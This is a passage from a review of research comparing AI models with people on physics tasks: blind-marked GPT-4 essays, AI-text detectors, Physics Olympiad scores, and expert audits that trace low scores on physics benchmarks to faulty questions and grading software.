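The follow-up, *Evaluating AI and human authorship quality in academic writing through physics essays* (Yeadon, Agra and colleagues, 2024), combined student and AI work in one set of 60 submissions, each containing five essays. Twenty students had written 30 of the submissions before ChatGPT's release, and a November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the other 30. The student and AI essays were almost the same length. Five markers with experience of the module marked every submission without knowing its author, which produced 300 marks.

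The students' submissions averaged 66.9% and GPT-4's 65.7%. A *t*-test gave *p* = 0.107, meaning a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if there were no real difference. This is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Marker | Students' average | GPT-4's average | Correlation between the mark and suspicion of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2% | 63.1% | 0.13 |
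| 2 | 67.4% | 66.3% | −0.38 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 61.4% | −0.43 |
| 4 | 73.3% | 72.5% | −0.68 |
| 5 | 66.5% | 65.3% | 0.10 |

A result that is not significant doesn't prove the two groups are equal. All five markers gave the students slightly higher average marks. The test also pooled marks from strict and lenient markers, which added scatter and made a small difference harder to detect. A rough recalculation that allows for each marker's strictness puts the students' lead between zero and about 2.3 marks. The study therefore can't rule out that students were slightly better, but it makes a large difference in marks unlikely.

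Even the small lead is uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues reused the essays in their 2026 study of AI marking and reported averages of 66.2% for students and 66.4% for AI, without explaining the change.

Bias against AI could also have produced the students' one-mark lead. The markers knew that some of the essays might be AI-written, and three of the five tended to give lower marks to essays they suspected. The markers suspected GPT-4's essays somewhat more often than the students', so a penalty of a few marks for suspected AI use would be enough to create the gap. But they recorded their suspicions after marking, so they may instead have suspected some essays because they were weak.

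The students may not have been at their best either, because 20 of their 30 submissions came from practice assignments, on which some may have made less effort. The other ten came from an assignment that counted towards the module.

Yeadon and colleagues estimate that a randomly chosen GPT-4 submission would get at least an upper second 81% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for student submissions. GPT-4's chance ranges from about 62% with marker 3 to 97% with marker 2, so the choice of marker matters more than whether a student or GPT-4 wrote the essays.

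### Why similar marks don't prove similar quality

The markers hardly agreed on which submissions were better. Yeadon and colleagues (2026) calculated the rank correlation between each pair of markers, which would be 1 if both put the submissions in the same order and about 0 if their orders were unrelated. The average was 0.05. On a typical submission, two markers differed by about seven marks.

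One possible reason is that the submissions were of similar quality, so there were few real differences for the markers to agree on. Another is that five short essays, judged as a whole, give markers too little evidence to judge quality reliably. In that case the marks would barely reflect quality, and a real difference between GPT-4 and the students could have gone unnoticed.

Durham's blind comparison of coding assignments, in which GPT-4 scored well below the students, makes this a serious concern. Markers in that study ranked individual plots in much the same order, with a correlation of about 0.8. Together, the two studies fit the view that GPT-4 matched students only where markers could not reliably tell good work from bad, although GPT-4 may simply have been worse at coding than at writing essays.

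This objection hardly matters to a university that wants to know what mark an AI-written submission would get, because the module's real markers are people like these and would have given GPT-4 about the same mark as a student. It does matter for any claim that GPT-4 understood the history and philosophy of physics as well as the students did.

The marks also can't be compared across the two studies. GPT-4 was a stronger model than davinci-003 but scored five marks lower. The most likely explanation is a difference in the marking or the questions, which is why the students' submissions in the second study are important.

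The format probably suits a language model. Three hundred words is enough to outline a debate but not to develop a long argument, and covering five separate topics takes broad knowledge. Many of the questions are also standard ones that textbooks and websites discuss at length. Good marks here are therefore only weak evidence that a model would do well on dissertations or on essays about unfamiliar topics.

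### Recognising AI-written essays

After marking each submission, the five markers said whether its author was definitely AI, probably AI, probably human or definitely human. If "definitely" and "probably" are treated alike, the markers were right 68%, 67%, 63%, 57% and 57% of the time. Yeadon and colleagues call this only marginally better than chance. That is fair for the two markers at 57%, but the top two got about 40 of 60 right, which someone guessing would rarely do.

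Still, none of them was reliable enough to support an accusation. A third of the submissions that markers called "definitely AI" were by students.

Markers were more suspicious of essays that contained long dashes or numbered points. The AI submission they recognised most often included an answer laid out as a list, with stray asterisks left over from GPT-4's bold formatting. A student who proofread the essay would probably have removed the asterisks. The AI submission that most often passed as human used "we" a lot.

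Yeadon and colleagues also ran the 60 submissions through five AI detectors. The last row of the table combines the five markers' opinions of each submission.

| Detector | AI submissions flagged (of 30) | Student submissions wrongly flagged (of 30) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | 29 | 0 | 98% |
| Hive Moderation | 30 | 4 | 93% |
| Radar | 25 | 2 | 88% |
| QuillBot | 30 | 10 | 83% |
| Sapling | 30 | 18 | 70% |
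| Five markers combined | 15 | 6 | 65% |

These accuracy figures are based on half the work being by AI. Suppose six students in a class of 60 submit AI-written essays. At the rates in the table, QuillBot would flag all six but also 18 of the 54 honest students, so three-quarters of the students it flagged would be innocent. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged none of the student submissions, but there were only 30 of them, so its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 11%, or about six of the 54 honest students.

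The detectors also had an easy task, because the AI submissions were unedited GPT-4 text. Yeadon and colleagues tried several paraphrasing tools and found that they made little difference, but they did not test essays that a person had rewritten. They expected most of the students to be native English speakers, so the results may not hold for non-native speakers. The results also do not show how well today's detectors recognise today's models.

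Yeadon and colleagues suggest that universities treat a text as human-authored if AI wrote no more than half of it. This rule would be hard to enforce with the detectors they tested, because the percentage a detector reports is typically a confidence score that AI wrote the text, not the share of the text that AI wrote.

Markers who are not looking for AI may notice even less. The heise online news report *Artificial intelligence* describes an experiment at the University of Reading in which Peter Scarfe and his team slipped more than 30 texts by GPT-4 into psychology exams. Markers failed to detect 94% of them. University admissions officers did better in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). They could often tell AI text from human text, and they gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. Admissions essays are supposed to sound personal, so AI writing may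 stand out more in them than in a short essay about Kuhn and Popper.

### Facts, references and longer writing

Neither Durham study reports a systematic check for factual errors or invented references. The marking criteria include "appropriate factual information", so markers could have deducted marks for mistakes they noticed, but the papers do not give the number of mistakes. The criteria do not mention references.

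The full essay printed in the 2022 paper contains almost nothing a checker could verify. It argues that physics is not based purely on facts that follow from observations, but it names no physicist, experiment, date or source. At 328 words, it is also over the limit.

In the Hull study's 2023–24 tests, Pimbblet and Morrell had GPT-4 write literature reviews and plans for three possible final-year projects, which they gave an average mark of 76%. They found that GPT-4 could cite real sources when prompted suitably. It scored only 56% on a piece of astronomy coursework that asked students to answer an imaginary email requesting help with designing a computer simulation, although its citations were correct there too. Pimbblet and Morrell judged longer prose to be among GPT-4's weaker areas overall. Because there were so few pieces of work and no blind marking, these results are weak evidence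 of how GPT-4 would compare with students on a long essay.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Durham's blind comparison with a newer model on physics essays, longer written explanations or laboratory reports. Yeadon wrote in 2026 that current models do extremely well on brief written explanations, but the scores he gave were for exam and textbook questions.

Recent research has mostly used AI to mark students' work rather than to write it. *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics* (2026) and *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) both study how AI assesses students' laboratory reports.

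In their 2026 study, Yeadon and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark the Durham essays. The models marked more harshly than people, averaging 52% against 66%. When the researchers showed the models five submissions with the human marks attached, their average rose to 64%, but their ranking of the essays was still unrelated to the human ranking. The human markers did not agree with one another either, so there was no reliable ranking for the models to match.

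The models also tended to give AI-written essays lower marks than students' essays. This may reflect real weaknesses that the human markers missed or a bias against GPT-4's style, but the marks alone can't show which. Historians and philosophers of physics could provide better evidence by checking each essay's facts and arguments. Their checks would also show whether newer models write better essays than GPT-4 did or just more polished ones.

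## Physics Olympiad papers compared with human contestants

Physics Olympiads avoid much of the difficulty of marking the Durham essays, where markers had no answer key and hardly agreed on which essays were better. Olympiad solutions are long, with later parts building on earlier ones, and official mark schemes award fractions of a point for each step. The organisers write new problems every year, so a model released before a contest is unlikely to have trained on them. They also publish contestants' scores, so researchers can compare a model with individual people as well as with an average.

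The best-known contest is the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). Each country sends up to five students, who take a five-hour theory exam worth 30 points and a five-hour experimental exam worth 20. At the 2025 contest in France, 37 of the 406 students won gold medals. Matching these students is a much greater achievement for a model than beating the average undergraduate on a concept inventory.

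### GPT-4o and o1-preview in the German Olympiad

Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, compared two OpenAI models with participants in the German selection contest. They began soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. They chose six mechanics problems that needed almost no figures from the 105 set in the 2022–2024 contests, and adapted two of the six to remove essential illustrations. Their results therefore do not show how well the models read diagrams.

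They gave GPT-4o each problem in four ways:

- with no instructions
- with a general request to explain every step and state all assumptions
- with a further request to name the relevant physics, solve the problem and check that the result is plausible
- with all of this and a worked example

O1-preview received only the general prompt. Each combination of model and prompt produced 20 solutions per problem, or 600 in total. Using the official marking schemes, one researcher marked every solution and another checked a tenth of them.

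The researchers simulated whole exams worth 48 points by combining one randomly chosen solution to each problem, both for the models and for the human participants. GPT-4o's average was 0.9 to 1.25 standard deviations above the participants', depending on the prompt, and o1-preview's was 2.3 standard deviations above. The general request helped GPT-4o somewhat. The longer instructions and the worked example added nothing overall, although the example did help on a rocket problem that used the same two principles.

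These figures probably exaggerate the models' lead. Strong students tend to do well on several problems, so totals that mix solutions from different students vary less than real exam scores. This makes the same gap look larger in standard deviations. Many participants were also under time pressure and may have skipped a problem. GPT-4o clearly beat them on only three of the six problems, including the rocket problem, which came near the end of their exam.

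In some errors, the model did not use a result it had already found. One problem compares a helicopter on Earth and on Mars. A rotor's lift is proportional to the air density *ρ* and the square of the rotor's frequency *f*. The lift must equal the weight *mg* for the helicopter to hover, so *f* is proportional to √(*g*/*ρ*). GPT-4o usually calculated Mars's weaker gravity correctly but then left it out, in some cases by setting the lift on the two planets equal. This made the rotor frequency needed on Mars about 1.6 times too high. O1-preview did not make this mistake and scored 9 out of 10 every time.

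Both models had trouble with problems that required visualizing a situation. Neither ever correctly worked out how air molecules bounce off a cone-shaped rocket tip, and both left out the energy of the water that a capsizing iceberg displaces. They also stated formulas without deriving them. On a Doppler effect problem, o1-preview lost most of the marks for some of its solutions because it used a correct approximation without deriving it, though it could supply a derivation when asked.

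Four of the six problems were public, with solutions, before the models' training data ended in October 2023. The other two were about pulling a sled and the Doppler effect. The models beat the participants on the sled problem, but mostly did not differ significantly from them on the Doppler problem. Memorisation can't explain the sled result, but two problems are too few to show how much it helped on the other four.

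### The 2025 International Olympiad

In September 2025, Yu, Wan and colleagues published *HIPHO*, a larger comparison that tested 30 models on 13 exam papers from seven Olympiads and similar contests held in 2024 and 2025. They ran each problem eight times and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the solutions, following the official marking scheme where one was available.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of the models tested on the 2025 IPhO theory paper, 22.7. The best contestant scored 29.2, and 21 of the 37 gold medallists beat the model. Contestants were marked out of 30 and models out of 29.4, because Yu and colleagues removed the 0.6 points for drawing diagrams, which most of the models could not do.

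*P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) added newer models to the same test, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning settings.

| | Reported | IPhO 2025 | European Olympiad 2025 | Gold-level scores in 13 contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 22.3 | 10.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | September 2025 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 12 |
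| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 13 |
| Lowest gold medallist | – | 19.7 | 16.5 | – |
| Best contestant | – | 29.2 | 27.0 | – |

The models' results varied more between contests than the number of gold-level scores suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned a gold-level score in 12 contests but scored barely half as much as the best contestant in the European one, which emphasises creative problem-solving. On a 2024 mechanics test from southern China, GPT-5 scored 79, while the best published human score was 51. The organisers published scores only for contestants from Hong Kong.

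The gold threshold of 19.7 is also generous. The IPhO awards medals on combined theory and experiment scores, but Yu and colleagues used the lowest theory score of any gold medallist, who must have made up for it in the experiment. *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a threshold of 20.8, which is what it would have been if the 37 highest theory scores had won gold. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 23.4, which is close to the gold medallists' median and so looks more like a typical gold score than a minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 22.7 would earn gold under the first two thresholds and silver under the third.

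Marking adds further uncertainty. Yu and colleagues gave full credit for any correct final answer, so models gained marks even when they reached it through faulty reasoning. The AI marker and a human expert both marked one exam by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their totals were almost identical, at 24.6 and 24.8, partly because the AI marker's errors offset each other. It gave 1.6 points too many on one part and 1.0 too few on another.

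On the 2025 paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.4 with Qiu and colleagues' human markers, 22.7 with the AI marker and 24.1 with the Olympiad medallists who marked for Zhao and colleagues. A two-point difference between models in separate studies is therefore little evidence that one is better.

Figures were again associated with lower scores. Across the 13 contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 86% on problems without a figure, 81% where the figure only illustrated the text, 75% where it specified variables or a layout, and 67% where it contained data. These were different problems, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of the figures. Luo and colleagues found that their text-only model, P1, scored 21.2 on the 2025 IPhO paper, while P1-VL, a similar model that could process images, scored 21.0. But P1-VL did better over all 13 contests, so the ability to process images probably helped on other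 papers.

### Tools for measuring and checking

In 2025, Qiu and colleagues built Physics Supernova, an agent system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent system is software that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a calculator or a program for reading images. In Physics Supernova, the model chooses which tool to use at each step. One tool sends a single high-resolution figure to a separate session that only reads the figure, and another checks a draft answer for errors.

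Human graders gave the system an average of 23.5 out of 30 points over five runs on the 2025 IPhO theory paper, compared with 21.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The system's score would have ranked 14th among the 406 contestants on theory, and the model's score 30th. The model is unlikely to have been trained on the exam questions, because Google released its stable version on 17 June 2025 and the exam took place on 21 July.

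Removing the checking tool lowered the average to 22.4, and removing the figure tool lowered it to 22.8. With only five runs, the second drop could be due to chance. The figure tool's benefit is clearer on the first problem, which requires reading three peaks, at 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz, from a graph of radio signals from moving gas. Without the tool, the model read the third peak as 0.28 in all five runs and the first as 0.04 or 0.05. The gas's speed is proportional to these values, so reading 0.05 for 0.03 makes the speed two-thirds too high. The tool reduced the average error from 0.015 to 0.004 MHz, although one of the five readings made with it was still poor.

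The tools helped most on a question about Cox's timepiece, an 18th-century clock powered by changes in air pressure, where they raised the system's average from 3.0 to 3.6 out of 6.7 points. The system still lost more points there than on any other question. The medallists working with Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 no marks on two parts of the same question because it had missed a constraint on the total force, which made its later equations irrelevant.

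### A perfect theory score in March 2026

Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, reports that an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview earned all 30 points in each of five runs. The agent worked through each problem one part at a time, keeping its earlier answers in the conversation.

For the second problem, which includes the clock, the agent wrote four separate solutions to each part. It compared them in pairs, looked for errors and combined each pair into one solution, then did the same with the two that remained.

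This step corrected a repeated mistake. In one part, a force pushes a mass away from its starting point, but five of the 20 initial solutions had an extra minus sign, which made the force pull the mass back. In the next part, five of 20 also added a minus sign when copying the correct result. Huang suspects that the model had seen too many problems about springs, where a force proportional to displacement does pull back. The early models at University College London likewise tended to solve a more familiar problem than the one they were given.

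Whenever the agent compared a solution with the right sign and one with the wrong sign, it produced the right one. If each solution has a 25% chance of the error and the errors are independent, one solution per part gets both parts right 56% of the time. With two solutions per part this rises to about 88%, and with four to over 99%. Huang estimates that a version with two solutions would get full marks on this problem about 90% of the time.

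The other two problems require measurements from figures, which the model could not make reliably by looking. There the agent followed these steps:

1. It solved the part without measuring tools.
2. It checked whether the solution relied on a measurement and, if so, described the quantity to be measured.
3. It sent the figure and the description to a separate session, which could write a Python program to locate objects and count the pixels between them.
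4. It measured three times and took the median, so one bad reading would not matter.
5. It rewrote the solution with the new value.

When a point lay exactly on a grid line, the model could read the intended value directly, while the program's pixel counting might introduce an error of about 1%. The agent therefore let the model choose between the two methods.

Huang also prepared the figures by hand, cropping empty margins and splitting two-panel figures. Gemini uses about 2,240 tokens for an image at the highest resolution, so cropping leaves more tokens for the figure's content.

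The agent's perfect score is not fully comparable with a contestant's. Huang found errors in the official paper with the model's help and corrected them before the test. For instance, one graph showed gas approaching the Sun while another figure implied that it was moving away. Huang marked the solutions alone, accepted written descriptions in place of drawings, and did not penalise the agent for omitting minor steps. On one part, the official scheme awards 0.2 points for two limiting cases that the question doesn't ask for, and some of the agent's solutions left them out. Huang also looked for a combination of methods that would earn full marks on this paper and did not test the agent on another.

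The model could also have been trained on the problems. Its stated knowledge cutoff is January 2025, six months before the exam, but Google released it in February 2026. Huang points out that a cutoff usually describes only the first, largest stage of training, and that companies may add newer problems in later stages. The repeated sign errors suggest that the model was not simply reproducing the official solution, at least in those parts. The same concern about training data applies to the 26.3 points that Google reported for Gemini 3 Deep Think in early 2026, a score that Gemini itself assigned.

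### Contests held in 2026

Newer contests reduce the worry that models saw the problems in training. In *ScienceArena* (August 2026), Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on the 2026 IPhO theory paper, the US Physics Olympiad and the Nordic-Baltic Physics Olympiad. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, before the IPhO took place in July. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | IPhO 2025 (30) | IPhO 2026 (30) | US 2026 (150) | Nordic-Baltic 2026 (72) |
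|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | 29.75 | 146 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.41 | 29.75 | 148.5 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.10 | 29.75 | 148.25 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.08 | 29.75 | 150 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.29 | 26.05 | 132.5 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.94 | 21.95 | 145 | 37.6 |

All 14 models scored higher on the 2026 paper than on the 2025 paper. Their scores should have dropped if they had depended on having seen the 2025 problems. Six tied at 29.75, so the paper can no longer separate the leading models. All 14 are older than the best models of December 2026.

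The rise from the 2025 paper to the 2026 paper doesn't measure progress, because the same models were tested on both. The figures were also presented differently. Every model received written descriptions of them for the 2025 paper, while the eight that accept images received the original pages for the 2026 paper. The 2026 paper may also have been easier. Zhao and colleagues don't report contestants' scores for it, so it is unclear how 29.75 compares with the best score among the 381 students from 87 countries who competed, according to The Pioneer's *India tops International Physics Olympiad 2026 with 5 gold medals* (2026).

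Zhao and colleagues warn that a model's release date doesn't prove the problems were absent from its training data, because they could not establish when the exact version they tested became available. But training on the problems could explain these results only if several companies had updated their models with the new exam paper within weeks.

Gemini 3.5 Flash marked the 2026 solutions, including its own. On 2025 papers, its totals were within one point of the medallists', but nobody made the same comparison for 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 in every run of the 2026 IPhO test, while Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied by 2.5 points.

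These models answered one part at a time, with their earlier answers kept in context, and needed no elaborate agent. In a separate comparison of four models, this method worked better on all four exams than asking for the whole solution at once. GPT-5.5's score on an IPhO paper, for example, rose from 20.8 to 25.6. Breaking up a long problem helped much more than the wording of the prompt had helped GPT-4o in the German study.

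Zhao and colleagues also compared how models perform when the same information is given as an image or in words. They gave 12 models 12 questions that depend on an image, four each from physics, chemistry and biology. The models averaged 72.8% with the image, 71.7% with a checked written description and 49.9% with neither. They did about as well with the image as with the description, whereas the models in SeePhys Pro did worse when they had to read the image. Because only four questions were on physics, the newer result is weak evidence that the problem has gone away in that subject.

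One AI system, Huawei's assistant Xiaoyi (Celia in English), also entered the 2026 contest officially. It scored 28.6 of 30 on the theory paper under the official marking standards, according to Huawei's account, republished by 千龙网 as *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026). The account quotes the IPhO secretariat as saying this was the first time generative AI had successfully taken part in the theory contest. Huawei doesn't say how long the system took or how many attempts it made.

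### The experimental half

None of these scores include the experimental exam, which is worth 20 of the IPhO's 50 points. A perfect theory score is therefore only 60% of the points that decide medals, and a "gold medal" for a model means that its theory score is similar to those of gold medallists. Physics Today's *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads* (2026) reports that both 2026 competitions again set theoretical and experimental problems.

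The Nordic-Baltic contest combines theory and experiment in one exam. In 2025, experimental tasks made up 24 of its 72 points and drawing tasks another 4.5. Zhao and colleagues describe their tests as theory only but still give the 2026 exam a maximum of 72, so the lower scores on that exam may partly reflect tasks that the models had no way to do.

In experimental problems, contestants plan measurements, handle equipment and analyse imperfect data. Qiu and colleagues did not attempt these problems, partly because they had limited access to the instruments. They suggest using simulated experiments, which some Olympiads set during the pandemic. In these, a contestant chooses the settings, runs a program and analyses the readings. A model could take such an exam without a robot. The exam would test planning and data analysis, but not the handling of real equipment.

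## Expert audits of the hardest physics benchmarks

GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 out of 30 on the 2026 Olympiad theory paper, but a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, seemed to struggle with two sets of harder problems, scoring 32% on CritPt and 47% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Sous (2026) points out in *Is Physics Dead?* that, at face value, the model got about half of graduate-level physics wrong. That was hard to reconcile with AI's recent solutions to open problems in mathematics, or with the experience of physicists who found the models very capable in their own work.

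CritPt contains 71 challenges written by more than 50 physicists, according to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Each resembles a small research project for a beginner, and none had been published before. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* and found that models such as GPT-5 showed some promise on narrow tasks but could hardly complete a full challenge. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from many subjects, including 230 in physics.

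The low scores could mean that the models reasoned badly or that the tests were faulty. A team based mainly at Yale University, including Sous, had physicists check which explanation was right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) attributes the low scores mainly to faults in the tests.

### Three reasons for a rejected answer

The team audited text-only questions with a definite final answer from six benchmarks. UGPhysics (undergraduate exercises), PHYBench (problems up to Olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) mostly use existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three, which models are less likely to have seen in training. These three are the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, and CMT-Benchmark (50 questions on the theory of solids and other condensed matter).

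Reviewers gave each case one of three labels:

- **Model error:** the question and the answer key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and the key are sound and the model's answer is right, but the marking software rejected it.
- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or the key is wrong.

For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers were physics PhD students, who looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

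| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Reviewers attributed 12 of the 250 rejections (5%) to model errors. This is not the model's error rate, and the audit's method kept the figure low. On PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each question, and a question entered the audit only if every attempt failed. Reviewers also labelled a flawed question as a benchmark error even if the model's answer was wrong.

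Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and agreed on the label for 140 of them (71%). A third person decided the other 56. In 34 of those, the first two disagreed about whether the question or the grader was at fault, and neither label counts as a model error. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake. Even if all 22 had been labeled model errors, there would have been at most 34 model errors among the 250. A shared bias is harder to rule out, because every reviewer also saw a preliminary review written by an AI.

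### Right answers marked wrong

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top of them. Each ball has weight *P*, and the task is to find the tension *T* in the rope.

The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron. A line from the top centre to a lower one makes an angle *θ* with the vertical, where tan *θ* = 1/√2. Each lower ball carries a third of the top ball's weight, so the top ball pushes it outwards with a horizontal force of (*P*/3) × (1/√2). The rope pulls each lower ball in two directions 60° apart, which gives an inward force of √3 *T*. The two forces balance, so

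*T* = *P*/(3√2 × √3) = *P*/(3√6)

GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The key has √6*P*/18, which is equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows. PHYBench's software scores an answer by how closely the expression matches the one in the key, and it gave the model zero.

PRISM-Physics had the same weakness. Its software rejected a four-part answer about a diver slowing down in water, although the reviewer called it identical to the reference solution. The differences were trivial, such as writing *bx*/*m* instead of (*b*/*m*)*x*.

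Such errors can also distort comparisons between models. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%, but both scored about 90% after correction. Gemini's 20-point lead probably reflected differences in how the two models write formulas more than differences in their physics ability.

### Questions without a right answer

Some benchmark errors are obvious on inspection. One PRISM-Physics problem requires finding how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but includes no distance, speed or timing data. The answer key lists 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information given was not enough to determine the time.

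A question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio (1 − cos *θ*₁₄)/(1 − cos *θ*₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. The answer key gives −√2, which must be wrong because a cosine is never greater than 1 and so the ratio can't be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. The error in the key came from a slip in the last line of arithmetic.

Others are closer to misunderstandings. One UGPhysics question involves a particle on a spring that moves through a resisting medium. At a certain level of resistance, called critical damping, the particle settles as fast as it can without overshooting. The question is whether less resistance could ever bring it back to its resting position sooner. The answer key gives "no", but for some starting conditions the particle does get there sooner and then overshoots. The question's author may have meant to ask about settling without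 overshoot.

The reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark repaired such questions where they could. One CritPt problem concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes interacting spins on a honeycomb lattice. With the strength of every interaction set to 1, the solver must find the number of lowest-energy states and their energy to three decimal places. But the problem doesn't give the formula for the energy, and physicists write spins in two ways. They use either Pauli matrices, *σ*, with values +1 and −1, or spin operators, *S* = *σ*/2, with values +½ and −½.

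Each term in the energy is a product of two neighbouring spins, and *S* × *S* = (*σ* × *σ*)/4, so the same arrangement has a quarter of the energy when the formula uses *S* instead of the Pauli matrices *σ*. One competent solver could therefore find −8 and another −2. The repaired question gives the formula with Pauli matrices, so only one answer is correct, but the solver still has to do all the physics.

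### Scores before and after correction

Ansari and colleagues report mean@4, a model's average accuracy over four attempts, and pass@4, the share of questions it solves at least once in four attempts. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's mean@4, except for the original CritPt score, which is a five-attempt average by Artificial Analysis, the company that maintains the *CritPt Benchmark* results page. The "correct" columns show each score multiplied by the number of questions.

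| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Correct before | Questions after | Score after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 27 | 87 | 90.2% | 79 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 13 | 74 | 94.6% | 70 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 83 | 82 | 92.1% | 75 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 47.3% | 96 | 116 | 78.7% | 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 31 | 49 | 87.2% | 43 |
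| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 23 | 54 | 87.5% | 47 |

The scores rose for different reasons. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, a better grader gave the model credit for many more answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the number of correct answers fell slightly after the correction, and the model's score rose from 47% to 79% only because 86 questions were removed from the total.

Those 86 were all questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Of the 116 that remained, it had solved 104 during the audit. Nobody checked those 104 for flaws, so the procedure could remove flawed questions that lowered the model's score but not ones that raised it. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly despite a wrong key. That is a fair point, but they don't say how often this happened, so the corrected score could be several points too high or too low. The score also depends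 heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Two people reviewed 84 of this benchmark's questions, and on 13 of them they disagreed about whether the question or the model was at fault.

CMT-Benchmark provides the cleanest comparison. Specialists checked all 50 questions, including those the model had answered correctly, and found errors in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one. The same grader marked the answers before and after, so the rise in the model's score from 61% to 87% must come almost entirely from the repairs. The repairs also took some judgement. In a multiple-choice question about quantum spins, assumptions added during the repair changed the correct choices from a and c to a, b and c.

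The corrected questions are still hard enough to separate models.

| Model | Tools | Humanity's Last Exam, physics | CMT-Benchmark | CritPt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | yes | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | yes | 75.7% | 85.2% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K3 | yes | 72.8% | 84.2% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 64.9% | 78.1% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | yes | 51.1% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 38.8% | 54.6% | 28.2% |

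The table is not a fair ranking because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B had no tools, while the others could at least run code. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash could also search the web, which is a concern for Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers are public.

Ansari and colleagues describe the leading benchmarks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models have little room to improve their scores. That description fits the three benchmarks built from existing material, where all three leading models scored 85–95%. It fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, since GPT-5.6-Sol still failed about one attempt in five.

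The organisations behind that exam have since published their own cleaned version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions from all subjects. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions. Both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. There is no separate score for physics.

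### Why CritPt scores rose so much

The rise on CritPt, from 32% to 88%, is the largest among the expert-written tests and the hardest to explain. The official answers are secret and the grading server reports only a total score, so the reviewers solved the problems themselves and compared the models' answers with their own. They covered 56 of the 70 scored problems and found errors in 21, of which they repaired 19 and dropped two.

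Leaving out 14 problems can't explain much of the rise. A score of 32.3% on 70 problems is about 23 correct answers. Even if all 23 had been among the 56 remaining problems, GPT-5.6-Sol would have scored only about 40% on them.

Repairing the questions also explains little of the increase in score. With the original wording, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems when graded against the reviewers' answers, so it must have answered many of the flawed questions as they were intended.

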